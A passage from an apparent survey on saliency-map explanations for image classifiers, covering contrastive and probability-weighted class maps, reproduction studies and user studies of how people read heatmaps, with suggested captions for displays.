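$$D_{cj}(x)=\nabla\big(f_c(x)-f_j(x)\big)=\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_j(x)$$

A positive score means that increasing the pixel's value would widen the lead of $c$ over $j$. The same difference gives the normal vector of the boundary between the two classes, but we compute it at the input, so we don't need to find the boundary. Swapping the classes reverses every sign. The maps of $c$ against each competitor also determine the map for any other pair, because $D_{cj}-D_{ck}=D_{kj}$.

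The subtraction removes evidence that both classes share. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses a linear classifier to show why this is needed. If we add the same amount to a feature's weight for every class, all the logits change equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the ordinary maps change. For example, adding 5 to each class's first weight turns the gradients $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ into $(7,0)$ and $(6,1)$. Both ordinary maps now highlight feature 1, while the pairwise map is still $(1,-1)$.

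An early experiment found the same problem in image classifiers. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain a classifier's output for a picture of a zebra and an elephant. The maps for the two classes were the same and highlighted both animals. A contrastive version of the method highlighted only the zebra when explaining the class "zebra". Gu and colleagues warn that their contrastive maps always differ between classes but are not always meaningful to a person. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) built similar "Why P, rather than Q?" maps on Grad-CAM.

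### Weighting the competitors by probability

If we want one map that covers all the competitors, the network's own probabilities supply the weights. The probability of class $c$ is $p_c=e^{f_c}/\sum_k e^{f_k}$, so

$$\log p_c=f_c-\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$$

Differentiating the last term gives each class's gradient multiplied by its probability:

$$\nabla\log p_c=\nabla f_c-\sum_k p_k\nabla f_k$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so we can write $\nabla f_c$ as $\sum_k p_k\nabla f_c$ and move it inside the sum. The term for $c$ itself is zero, which leaves

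$$\nabla\log p_c=\sum_{j\neq c}p_j\big(\nabla f_c-\nabla f_j\big)=\sum_{j\neq c}p_jD_{cj}$$

The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the sum of the pairwise maps, each weighted by its competitor's probability. These weights add up to $1-p_c$, so dividing the sum by $1-p_c$ gives a weighted average of the pairwise maps, in which competitor $j$ has weight $p_j/(1-p_c)$.

Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The competitors' shares are $0.3/0.4=75\%$ and $0.1/0.4=25\%$, compared with 50% each in a plain average. If the pairwise map against the runner-up is $(2,0)$ and the map against the third class is $(0,4)$, the results are:

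| Display | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up only | 2 | 0 |
| Plain average | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted by probability | 1.5 | 1 |

The plain average ranks region 2 first, while the weighted average ranks region 1 first. The third class has a share of 25% but still accounts for 40% of the weighted map's total because its map has higher scores.

With many classes, the runner-up may have little influence on the weighted average. Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.5, the runner-up 0.1, and 80 other classes 0.005 each. The runner-up is 20 times as likely as any other competitor, but it has only 20% of the competitors' total probability. If its pairwise map is $(1,0)$ and the other 80 maps are all $(0,1)$, the weighted average is $(0.2, 0.8)$. The 80 maps could plausibly agree if their classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog. If they point in different directions,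 they partly cancel and the runner-up matters more.

The weighted map takes no more work to compute than an ordinary one. The backward pass simply starts from the probability instead of the logit, since $\nabla p_c=p_c\nabla\log p_c$ has the same pattern as the weighted map. Wang and Wang prove that their "weighted contrast", which uses the same shares, is equivalent to explaining the probability. They extend the result to Grad-CAM without its last step, which sets negative values to zero.

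The equality fails if we rescale the pairwise maps individually before adding them. With Integrated Gradients, it holds at every point on the path, but the probabilities change from point to point, so the finished map is not generally a mixture of the finished pairwise maps in fixed shares.

The scores in the log-probability map also shrink as the network becomes more confident. At $p_c=0.99$, they are 1% of the weighted average. Rescaling for display hides this, but it affects comparisons of raw scores between images. The gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, gives the weighted average without the shrinking.

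### Testing the weighted maps

Wang and Wang compared the weighted map with an ordinary map, a plain average over the competitors and a map that used only the runner-up as a competitor. For a network that distinguishes 200 types of bird, the plain average looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM, because each of the 199 competitors has a weight of only 1/199 and their positive and negative scores tend to cancel.

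One photograph shows how the ordinary and weighted maps differ. The network gave it a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. Wang and Wang blurred everything that scored negatively on the albatross map, which should have raised the albatross's probability. It fell to 0.013 when they used ordinary Grad-CAM, but rose to 0.835 when they used the weighted version.

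They repeated this kind of test on five collections of similar-looking classes, such as birds, cars and dishes, using only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept either the positively or the negatively scored regions visible and measured each class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the test on the birds. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM when blurring hides the rest of the image.

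| What is visible | 2022, ordinary | 2022, weighted | 2025, ordinary | 2025, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class: whole image | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Top class: positive regions | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class: negative regions | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up: whole image | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Runner-up: positive regions | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
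| Runner-up: negative regions | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The sign of an ordinary Grad-CAM score was almost useless for the runner-up class. In the 2022 results, the runner-up's share was 0.406 with only the positive regions visible and 0.418 with only the negative ones. The weighted map clearly separated positive and negative regions, and the reproduction confirms this. Eriksson and colleagues also hid the same number of pixels for both types of map, so the size of the highlighted area does not explain the difference.

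They note that the result is unsurprising because the test measures probabilities and the weighted map comes from the gradient of a probability. They add that explaining the probability was already common practice, so they see the 2022 paper's main contribution as showing what such a map means.

The reproduction conflicts with the original in several places, including how the heatmaps look. Wang and Wang report that ordinary maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary Grad-CAM in every image they displayed. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but they could not check because the 2022 paper does not describe the procedure. Readers should therefore be careful about judging a map by how much of it is red, since that may depend on the drawing software.

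They also corrected an experiment in which Wang and Wang slightly altered images in the direction of each map. The 2022 paper gives a limit of 0.001 on the change to each pixel, but Wang and Wang confirmed that they had used 0.003. The printed formula would not have enforced any such limit, because it lets a pixel take any value from 0 to 1. The main finding held after these corrections. Altering images in the direction of the weighted or runner-up map raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy, while using the ordinary map or the plain average mainly raised the logit.

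The weighted map adds little when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues tested birds whose runner-up class had a probability below 0.1 and whose top class averaged 0.985. Keeping only the positive regions gave 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted one. The negative regions differed somewhat more, at 0.442 and 0.351 respectively. One reason they give for the similarity is that the many competing classes with tiny probabilities largely cancel one another out, leaving something close to the predicted class's own map.

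On a vision transformer, which mixes information from distant parts of the image, most of the Grad-CAM maps, ordinary or weighted, made no sense. Maps that traced the network's attention back to the input worked better. Weighting the competing classes can't fix an attribution method that doesn't suit the network.

### Merging the class maps without signs

Fantozzi, Fantozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Analysis in XAI for Multi-Class Classification of Oral Lesions*, merge all four class maps from a network that classifies photographs of the mouth as normal, benign, premalignant or malignant. They weight each class's LIME scores by a function of that class's probability, then add up the absolute differences between all pairs of classes. They don't use the union or intersection of the maps because, they argue, the union could cover the whole picture and the intersection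 could be empty.

The merged map shows where the classes differ but not which class a region favours, which a dentist would presumably want to know. If the weights are equal, a region that scores $+1$ for benign and $-1$ for malignant gets the same merged value as one with the scores reversed.

A second problem is that Fantozzi and colleagues apply the weights before taking the differences. A region with the same score for every class can then count as discriminative, which they say it should not. In one of their cases, the network gave probabilities of 0.704 for benign and 0.295 for normal. With their usual setting, a positive score is multiplied by 1.94 for benign and by 0.06 for normal, so a region that scores 1 for both classes ends up with a difference of 1.88. The two published examples look sensible, and the merged maps ignore the black bands at the edges of the photographs, but two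 examples are little evidence for the method.

### How much the maps for two classes overlap

Grad-CAM is not the only method whose maps for the top two classes often look alike. *CASE* tested six methods on four networks, using the correctly classified images from samples of 1,000. A method passed if the median overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the two maps was significantly below 50%. These are the results for ImageNet:

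| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| ScoreCAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of method. On DenseNet, every method passed when the maps came from the last convolutional layer, but only ScoreCAM and CASE passed when they came from the final normalisation layer.

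Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of them, so random maps would easily pass a test with a 50% threshold. Passing therefore doesn't show that the differences are meaningful. High overlap can also be correct. If a network recognises both a husky and a malamute by the head, accurate ordinary maps for both classes should highlight the head.

The CASE method takes the gradient of the predicted class and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of three competing classes. These are the classes that the network most often confuses with the predicted class across a validation set, so they may not include the class ranked second for a given image.

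Removing a shared direction, as CASE does, can give a different result from subtracting a competitor's gradient. For the gradients $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, subtraction gives $(0,2)$, whereas CASE gives $(0.6, 1.8)$, which still credits feature 1. For the gradients $(2,0)$ and $(1,0)$, CASE would leave nothing, even though feature 1 favours the predicted class. The study checked 4,774 maps for such empty results and found none.

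CASE separated the classes but did not consistently improve fidelity. The study removed the top 5% of pixels and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. On ConvNeXt, the drop was 0.205 for CASE and 0.192 for Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On VGG, LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). According to the study's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but the study's table shows a smaller drop for Grad-CAM++ (0.102).

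Maps for two classes can also differ because the classes depend on different objects. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, July 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a sundae, to which a vision transformer gave probabilities of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The paper's method searches for a small mask that preserves a chosen output when a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the picture replaces everything outside it. The mask for ice cream covered part of the white scoop, and the mask for chocolate sauce covered part of the brown drizzle. Each covered less than 2% of the image. A mask that preserved the network's overall internal description of the picture covered about 10%, including both the scoop and the drizzle.

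If a display showed only the ice cream mask, viewers would not learn that the drizzle almost led the network to choose a different label. Averaging the two masks would highlight both areas without showing which class each one supports. These masks mark regions that are enough for a class, so they don't show whether the scoop also counts against chocolate sauce. A pairwise map would show this, and it could display evidence for the two classes in opposite colours.

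### Changing the competitor changes the question

Elisha and colleagues produce different maps of a sports car photograph for the questions "Why sports car?", "Why sports car and not convertible?" and "Why sports car and not other cars?". These maps are not interchangeable, so a caption should name any competing classes.

To compare a class $A$ with a group $G$, they explain the score $f_A-\sum_{j\in G}f_j$. This creates a problem if the scores are logits, as in the Grad-CAM formula they give for pairs of classes. Their group of cars contains nine classes besides sports car. A feature that raises every logit by 1 would score $1-9=-8$ and appear to count strongly against sports car, although it would leave every probability unchanged. We can avoid this by explaining

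$$f_A-\log\sum_{j\in G}e^{f_j}$$

The gradient of this score is a weighted average of the pairwise maps against the group's members, where each member's weight is its share of the group's total probability. This is the earlier weighted average restricted to the competitors we care about.

Elisha and colleagues also measured how well the maps identify pixels whose removal changes the comparison. For Grad-CAM on ResNet50, the score was 22.6 for comparisons with one class and 4.5 for comparisons with the rest of a group. They suggest that a single alternative may be easier to explain, but the scores aren't directly comparable because one formula uses the gap between two probabilities and the other uses an average of gains and losses.

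Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, examine how the evidence for a class changes with the competing class. They divide the difference between two logits among "concepts" rather than pixels, where a concept is a recurring pattern in the network's activations. They extract ten concepts from images of beagles and use them to compare beagles with two other kinds of dog.

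When the beagle was compared with the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, several concepts raised both logits, so their contributions largely cancelled out. One concept favoured the foxhound, although it came from pictures of beagles. More of the concepts favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback. For example, a concept that adds 3 to the beagle's logit, 2.8 to the foxhound's and 0.5 to the ridgeback's contributes 0.2 to the comparison with the foxhound and 2.5 to the comparison with the ridgeback. An ordinary beagle map would give it a score of 3 in both cases.

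Visser and colleagues checked their rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two top-ranked concepts. This changed the difference between the two classes' logits more than removing random concepts did. It also changed the difference more than removing the concepts most important to the predicted class alone, especially for concepts that favoured the competitor.

### Ordered grades

Some classes have a natural order. Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), so a network that predicts grade 2 could have chosen either neighbouring grade instead. For many networks, it makes no difference whether the heatmap explains the threshold with grade 1 or with grade 3.

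Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AGE-Net*, describe a network that computes one severity score $\gamma(x)$ and compares it with thresholds of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The distance from threshold $\tau_t$ is $\gamma(x)-\tau_t$. The threshold is a constant, so it disappears when we take the gradient:

$$\nabla\big(\gamma(x)-\tau_t\big)=\nabla\gamma(x)$$

All four gradient maps are identical. Other networks convert each distance into a probability of exceeding the threshold, $\sigma(\gamma-\tau_t)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The gradient is then

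$$\nabla\sigma(\gamma-\tau_t)=\sigma'(\gamma-\tau_t)\,\nabla\gamma$$

The factor $\sigma'$ is positive and the same for every pixel. With the standard logistic function and a severity of 2.4, it is about 0.25 for the threshold at 2.5 and 0.11 for the threshold at 0.5. The scores differ in size, but the maps are identical after normalisation, so selecting the map for the nearest threshold, averaging all four or weighting them would give the same heatmap.

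The direction of the question can still reverse the signs. The heatmap for "Why not a lower grade?" uses $\nabla\gamma$, and the one for "Why not a higher grade?" uses $-\nabla\gamma$. If the display takes absolute values, the two heatmaps are identical.

The result applies to gradients at the same input, and to Grad-CAM before it removes negative values. It does not cover maps that start from the nearest boundary point, because each threshold has its own boundary in the space of images. Integrated Gradients also gives the same map for every distance, but its maps for the probabilities can differ because $\sigma'$ changes along the path.

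Li and colleagues mention another common design, which splits grading into separate yes-or-no tasks, one for each threshold. If each task has its own output weights, the gradients can point in different directions. The output for "at least grade 1" might respond mainly to small bony growths, and the output for "at least grade 3" to a narrowed joint. The choice of threshold then matters, and an average would mix evidence for early and advanced disease. Display designers can tell which case applies by checking whether the thresholds share a single score.

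### What the runner-up comparison leaves out

A map against the runner-up leaves out every other competitor. In one of Wang and Wang's examples, the network gave a bird probabilities of 0.484 for groove-billed ani, 0.251 for fish crow and 0.182 for shiny cowbird. The fish crow had 49% of the probability not assigned to the ani and the cowbird had 35%, so the runner-up comparison left out about half of the competing weight. The weighted map showed that the bird's head favoured the cowbird over the ani, which the map against the fish crow did not show. For the sundae, chocolate sauce had 83% of the competing probability, so a runner-up map would have left out much less.

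Adding a runner-up map for the second-placed class doesn't help. That class's strongest competitor is the predicted class, so the new map is the first one with its signs reversed.

The choice of runner-up can be unstable, just like the choice of nearest boundary, for example when two competitors have probabilities of 0.201 and 0.199. The runner-up also may not be the class with the nearest boundary in input space.

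A pairwise map also hides evidence that the two classes share. A map of husky against malamute may be blank over most of the dog, because those areas support both breeds equally. A reader who took it as an answer to "Why husky?" would conclude that the network had not used most of the animal. The ordinary husky map would show this shared evidence, but not what distinguishes the breeds.

The most likely competing class may not be the one that matters most to the viewer. In Fantozzi and colleagues' uncertain case, the runner-up to "benign" was "normal", but a patient would probably care more about why the network ruled out cancer. Weighting the maps by probability would not help, because "malignant" had a probability of only 0.00009 and would receive about 0.03% of the weight. The display would have to show the pairwise map of benign against malignant to answer the patient's question, even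 though malignancy had such a low probability.

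## What viewers take away from one heatmap or several

User studies test whether people can do something useful with a heatmap, such as predict how the network's output will change when someone covers part of the picture. A map can score well on a deletion test and still not help viewers make such predictions.

### Several regions against a single heatmap

The clearest evidence for showing several regions comes from a display called a Structured Attention Graph. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) designed it for images with more than one sufficient region. They divide the image into a 7-by-7 grid and search for small sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the network's confidence with the rest of the image blacked out. Three such sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible, are at the top of the graph. Below each set are the versions with one patch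 removed, each labelled with the network's confidence. The graph keeps removing patches in this way until the confidence falls below 40%. A large drop shows that the removed patch mattered in that combination.

Sixty engineering students took part in the main comparison. One group used the graphs, another used Grad-CAM heatmaps, and a third used heatmaps from I-GOS, a method that finds a mask by optimisation. For each of ten photographs, the students saw two partly covered versions and picked the one they thought the network would assign to the original class with more confidence. They answered once without the explanation and once with it.

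Guessing would give an average score of 5 out of 10. Students scored 5.3 with Grad-CAM, 5.4 with I-GOS and 8.6 with the graph. The graph group's lead was more than two standard deviations, though the graph took longer to read. The heatmap groups were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, while the graph group was more confident when it was right.

However, the task suited the graph well, because the graph displays the network's confidence for partly hidden versions of an image and the questions were about other partly hidden versions of the same image. Clicking on an answer also highlighted the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. The result shows that people can use information about combinations of regions, but not that three maps are better than one for every purpose.

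A follow-up with 40 more students tested two reduced versions of the display. One group had the graph without clicking, and the other could click but saw only the top three regions, without the graph below them. Both scored significantly lower than the group with the full display. The group with the graph still scored higher than both heatmap groups, but Shitole and colleagues report no such comparison for the group with only the three regions. Placing several maps side by side may therefore help much less than showing how they are related.

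Many images would not need such a display, because most have only one sufficient region at the 90% threshold.

### Viewers forgive maps that cover too much

The way software draws a map also affects how people judge it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) split 90 people into three groups of 30 and showed Grad-CAM maps to one group as all-or-nothing masks, to another as contour lines and to the third as heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map with different display settings and selected every version they thought faithfully captured an outlined object.

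On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered most of the object but spilled far beyond it. They accepted only 2.41 when the map stayed mostly within the object but covered too little of it. They tolerated spillover most with contours (4.24) and heatmaps (3.90), and least with masks (2.63). Zhao and colleagues suggest that people use the shading to discount the fainter areas, which they can't do with a mask.

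This could give merged maps an undeserved advantage, because a maximum or an average usually covers more of the picture than a single map. Viewers may therefore prefer a merged map to a small sufficient region, even if the extra area comes from a faulty map. However, participants accepted fewer versions when a spilling map had a complicated scatter of values, as an average of many conflicting maps might have.

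For heatmaps, the setting that most influenced participants' choices was the lower cut-off, below which every score gets the darkest colour. When a map extended beyond the object, they preferred higher cut-offs, which trim it. Trimming an averaged map this way is risky because it can hide an alternative that only a few of the maps mark. If two of ten all-or-nothing maps mark a region, its average score is 0.2, and a cut-off of 0.3 removes it.

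### The choice of a single map

If a display shows only one map, the method used to make it can affect how well people understand the network without affecting how much they trust it. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, divided 166 graduates in information and communication technology into three groups and showed each group maps from one method. For each of 12 classes, participants studied three images with their maps and estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly. They then predicted which of six further images it would get right.

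| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of the map's total inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

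The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups, and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. The differences are small. Because the study had no group without maps, we can't tell whether any of the three methods helped. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants who received a less useful map gave no sign of noticing.

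These results complicate selecting a map by its quality score. Selecting by insertion would pick Grad-CAM, the most useful method here, but selecting by deletion or by overlap with the object would pick Guided Backpropagation. With only three methods, insertion's success could easily be a coincidence. And within the LIME group, participants estimated accuracy less well for classes whose maps had better insertion scores.

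In the Grad-CAM and LIME groups, participants did better on classes whose maps were more sensitive to slight changes in the image, the opposite of what Kares and colleagues had expected. The comparison covers only 12 classes, some of which may have been easier to judge, but it does not support the idea that giving steadier maps more weight helps viewers.

### Ratings of averaged maps

*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) provides a limited test of how people respond to averaging, because it includes SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps. Each survey received about 20 to 25 responses from people who knew machine learning but had not worked with explanation methods. In two of the experiments, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the maps justified a network's mistake, and whether maps for different photographs of one type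 of bird highlighted similar parts.

| Method | Justifies the mistake | Highlights similar parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.11 | 3.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 3.19 | 3.71 |

Averaging changed the ratings by at most 0.11 points, while the standard deviations were around 1. Smilkov and colleagues had found SmoothGrad's maps clearly more coherent by eye, but the ratings here were no higher. The survey also does not show what happens when an average merges real alternatives, because these averages only smooth out variation around one image.

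Medical researchers have averaged maps that differ in more important ways. In *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (2021), Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues trained groups of five networks to detect two eye diseases and averaged the networks' maps. In one photograph of a retina, all five networks correctly detected diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by diabetes. The first two responded to several kinds of lesion, including a pale patch called a soft exudate. The other three did not respond to the soft exudate, and the fifth did not respond to nearby bleeding either.

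Ayhan and colleagues describe the averaged maps as comprehensive because they bring together what the different networks used. That description is reasonable for a diagnosis the networks make together. But an ophthalmologist who saw only the average could easily think that all five networks relied on the soft exudate.

The averages were also too sparse for people to read easily, so the researchers enlarged the highlighted areas. This made tiny lesions look bigger than they were.

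Ayhan and colleagues compared these averaged maps with lesions that experts had outlined, but clinicians did not rate the maps. They also describe a separate study in which three experts graded maps from a single network for clinical relevance, on a scale from 0 to 5. The experts graded Guided Backpropagation and Deep Taylor decomposition, which passes positive scores back through the network, highest. Deep Taylor decomposition did less well in the comparison with outlines, so a good match with outlined lesions can't replace a clinician's opinion of a map.

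### When a convincing map accompanies a wrong diagnosis

A heatmap that looks right to a doctor can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI system's suggestions for chest X-rays. They had training in reading such images but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 cases: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were correct in 70% of cases. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained.

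Accuracy was similar across the four conditions when all cases were included. The effect of a map depended on whether its quality matched the correctness of the suggestion. Participants were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than with no explanation when a clinically sound map accompanied a wrong suggestion or a poor map accompanied a correct one. When quality and correctness matched, participants were 4.5 points more accurate with a map and text than with a map alone, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone.

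Participants' preferences were a poor guide to these effects. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same image classifier. Yet when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone.

This matters for rules that select or weight maps by how well they match human outlines, because such rules favour maps that look medically sensible, even when the network is wrong. Kayser and colleagues did not test any rule for merging maps, so the risk is an inference from how people responded to individual maps.

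Time also matters when a display has several maps. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 43.1 with a heatmap and text.

### Reading more into a map than it contains

None of these studies showed people an average, a selected map and the full set made from the same maps, so they don't measure the effect of choosing one display over another. A direct test could show each display to a separate group and ask every group the same questions about covered images.

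Until someone runs such a test, two concerns are only inferences. Viewers may think that all the bright regions on an averaged map work together, and they may mistake an unlabelled primary map for the whole explanation.

Research on other kinds of explanation makes both mistakes plausible. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an online study with 200 participants, examined whether people recognise what an explanation leaves out. It found that people read too much into easily understood explanations, and too confidently. The models used tabular data rather than images, so the effect may differ in size for heatmaps.

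*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) reports that lay people in that research who saw a picture of a model's decision surface often inferred how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, which the picture did not show. A viewer of a boundary heatmap could make the same mistake by treating the pixels that would reverse the decision as the ones that had produced the score.

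Xuan and colleagues doubt that a disclaimer is enough, because an explanation omits too many things to list and viewers may not know what to do with the warning. They propose adding a second explanation that corrects the most likely misunderstanding. For example, if a chart shows cholesterol as the largest contributor to a patient's predicted heart attack risk, the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. A second explanation could show that lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction.

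They express what explanation $Y$ adds to explanation $X$ as

$$IG(Y,X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of understandable information in $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the part that it shares with $X$. The two explanations should overlap enough for people to connect them, but not so much that the second is redundant. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the idea on users, and the formula needs a way of measuring understandable information before anyone can calculate a value for two heatmaps.

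It is still useful for choosing a second map to show. A rerun of SmoothGrad or a pairwise map with its two classes swapped would add almost nothing to the first map. A map of a second sufficient region, for the same image and class, would correct the impression that the network depends on one region.

### One image shown three ways

Suppose that a network recognises a bicycle in a photograph with a confidence of 0.95. A search finds three sufficient regions, each of which keeps at least 90% of that confidence and would fall below this level if it lost either of its parts:

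- front wheel and handlebars, with a confidence of 0.92
- front wheel and pedals, with a confidence of 0.90
- rear wheel and saddle, with a confidence of 0.88

We could average the three regions as all-or-nothing maps, show only the highest-confidence region as the primary map, or show all three with their confidences. In the average, the front wheel has a score of 0.67 and the other four parts each have 0.33. The table shows what a careful viewer could conclude about the network, assuming that uncovering more of the bicycle never lowers the confidence.

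| Question | Average | Primary map | All three maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part is in the most regions? | The front wheel | Unknown | The front wheel |
| Which parts are enough together? | Unknown | Front wheel and handlebars | Any of the three pairs |
| Is the rest of the bicycle enough without the front wheel? | Yes, if the viewer knows how to read the scores | Unknown | Yes, because the rear wheel and saddle are enough |
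| Is the rest enough without the front wheel and the saddle? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Why a bicycle and not a motorcycle? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The average is easy to misread. The front wheel is its brightest part, so a viewer may think the network needs it, but the rear wheel and saddle are enough without it. The front wheel is also not enough by itself. A viewer may also think the network combines all five parts, although each region contains only two.

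A viewer who knows that the map is an average of three sufficient regions can infer from a score of 0.67 that two of them contain the front wheel and that the third is sufficient without it. This inference fails if the software rescales the map so that its highest score is 1. The front wheel then scores 1 and the other parts score 0.5. Four regions that all contained the front wheel, with each of the other parts in two of them, would produce the same picture. In that case, covering the front wheel would break every region.

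The primary map doesn't give the false impression that all the parts work together, and someone can test it by showing the network only the front wheel and handlebars. However, viewers are likely to assume, wrongly, that the network uses nothing else. Without a caption, nothing on the display shows that the saddle and rear wheel are also enough.

Showing all three maps answers the most questions, but not the fourth. Covering the front wheel and the saddle disrupts all three regions, but the search may have missed another region that remains intact. Viewers could mistake the three regions for a complete list. A Structured Attention Graph would add the confidence for the front wheel alone and for the handlebars alone, but it would make the display more complicated.

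None of the displays compares the bicycle with a motorcycle, because all three regions were chosen to preserve the model's confidence in "bicycle". Comparing the two classes requires a pairwise map.

### What a caption should state

A caption should begin with the class, because people often can't identify it from the map. In another of Samuel and colleagues' experiments, participants saw an animal photograph with maps for the network's four most likely classes, and tried to pick the map for the correct class. They succeeded 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 31.7% with the plain gradient and 22.2% with Integrated Gradients, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If the map compares two classes, the caption should name both and show which colour favours each. The caption for a boundary map should name the class on the other side and give the distance, or state that the search found no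 boundary.

The caption should also give the rule for combining or choosing the maps, and what the scores mean under that rule. For the bicycle, it should say that the heatmap is an average of three maps, that each of the three is a sufficient region, and that the software has not rescaled the result. For a primary map, the caption should give the reason for choosing it, such as "highest confidence" or "best match with a doctor's outline". The reason matters because Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that a map chosen to match a doctor's outline could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

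Viewers can learn little from the number of maps unless they know where the maps came from. Fifty noisy copies of an image, five trained networks and three sufficient regions each give a set of maps, but only the maps of the three regions show alternatives within one network. If the maps come from several networks, viewers also need to know whether the networks made the prediction together or only one of them did.

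For maps with continuous scores, the standard deviation at each region is a reasonable measure of spread. For all-or-nothing maps, it adds nothing to the average, because if a share $p$ of the maps includes a region, the average is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In the bicycle example, the standard deviation is 0.47 for all five parts.

The overlap between maps is more informative in such cases. For two regions, we can measure it as the number of parts they share divided by the number they cover together. The first two bicycle regions share one part out of three, and the other two pairs share none, so the mean overlap is $(1/3+0+0)/3\approx0.11$. Viewers can tell from a low value that the average merges regions with little in common.

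A caption for the averaged bicycle map could read:

> This map averages three regions, each of which keeps at least 90% of this network's confidence in "bicycle". A score of 0.67 means two of the three regions include that part of the image. The regions overlap little (mean 0.11), and the network does not need all of them.

For the primary map, it could read:

> This heatmap shows one of three regions found that are each enough for the model to predict "bicycle". It was chosen because it keeps the highest confidence (0.92, compared with 0.95 for the whole image). The rear wheel and saddle are also enough without the parts shown here.

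The last sentence of the second caption corrects a specific mistake instead of giving a general warning, as Xuan and colleagues advise. A small picture of the rear wheel and saddle might work even better, since viewers may not read the text. No one has tested whether either caption would improve people's predictions.
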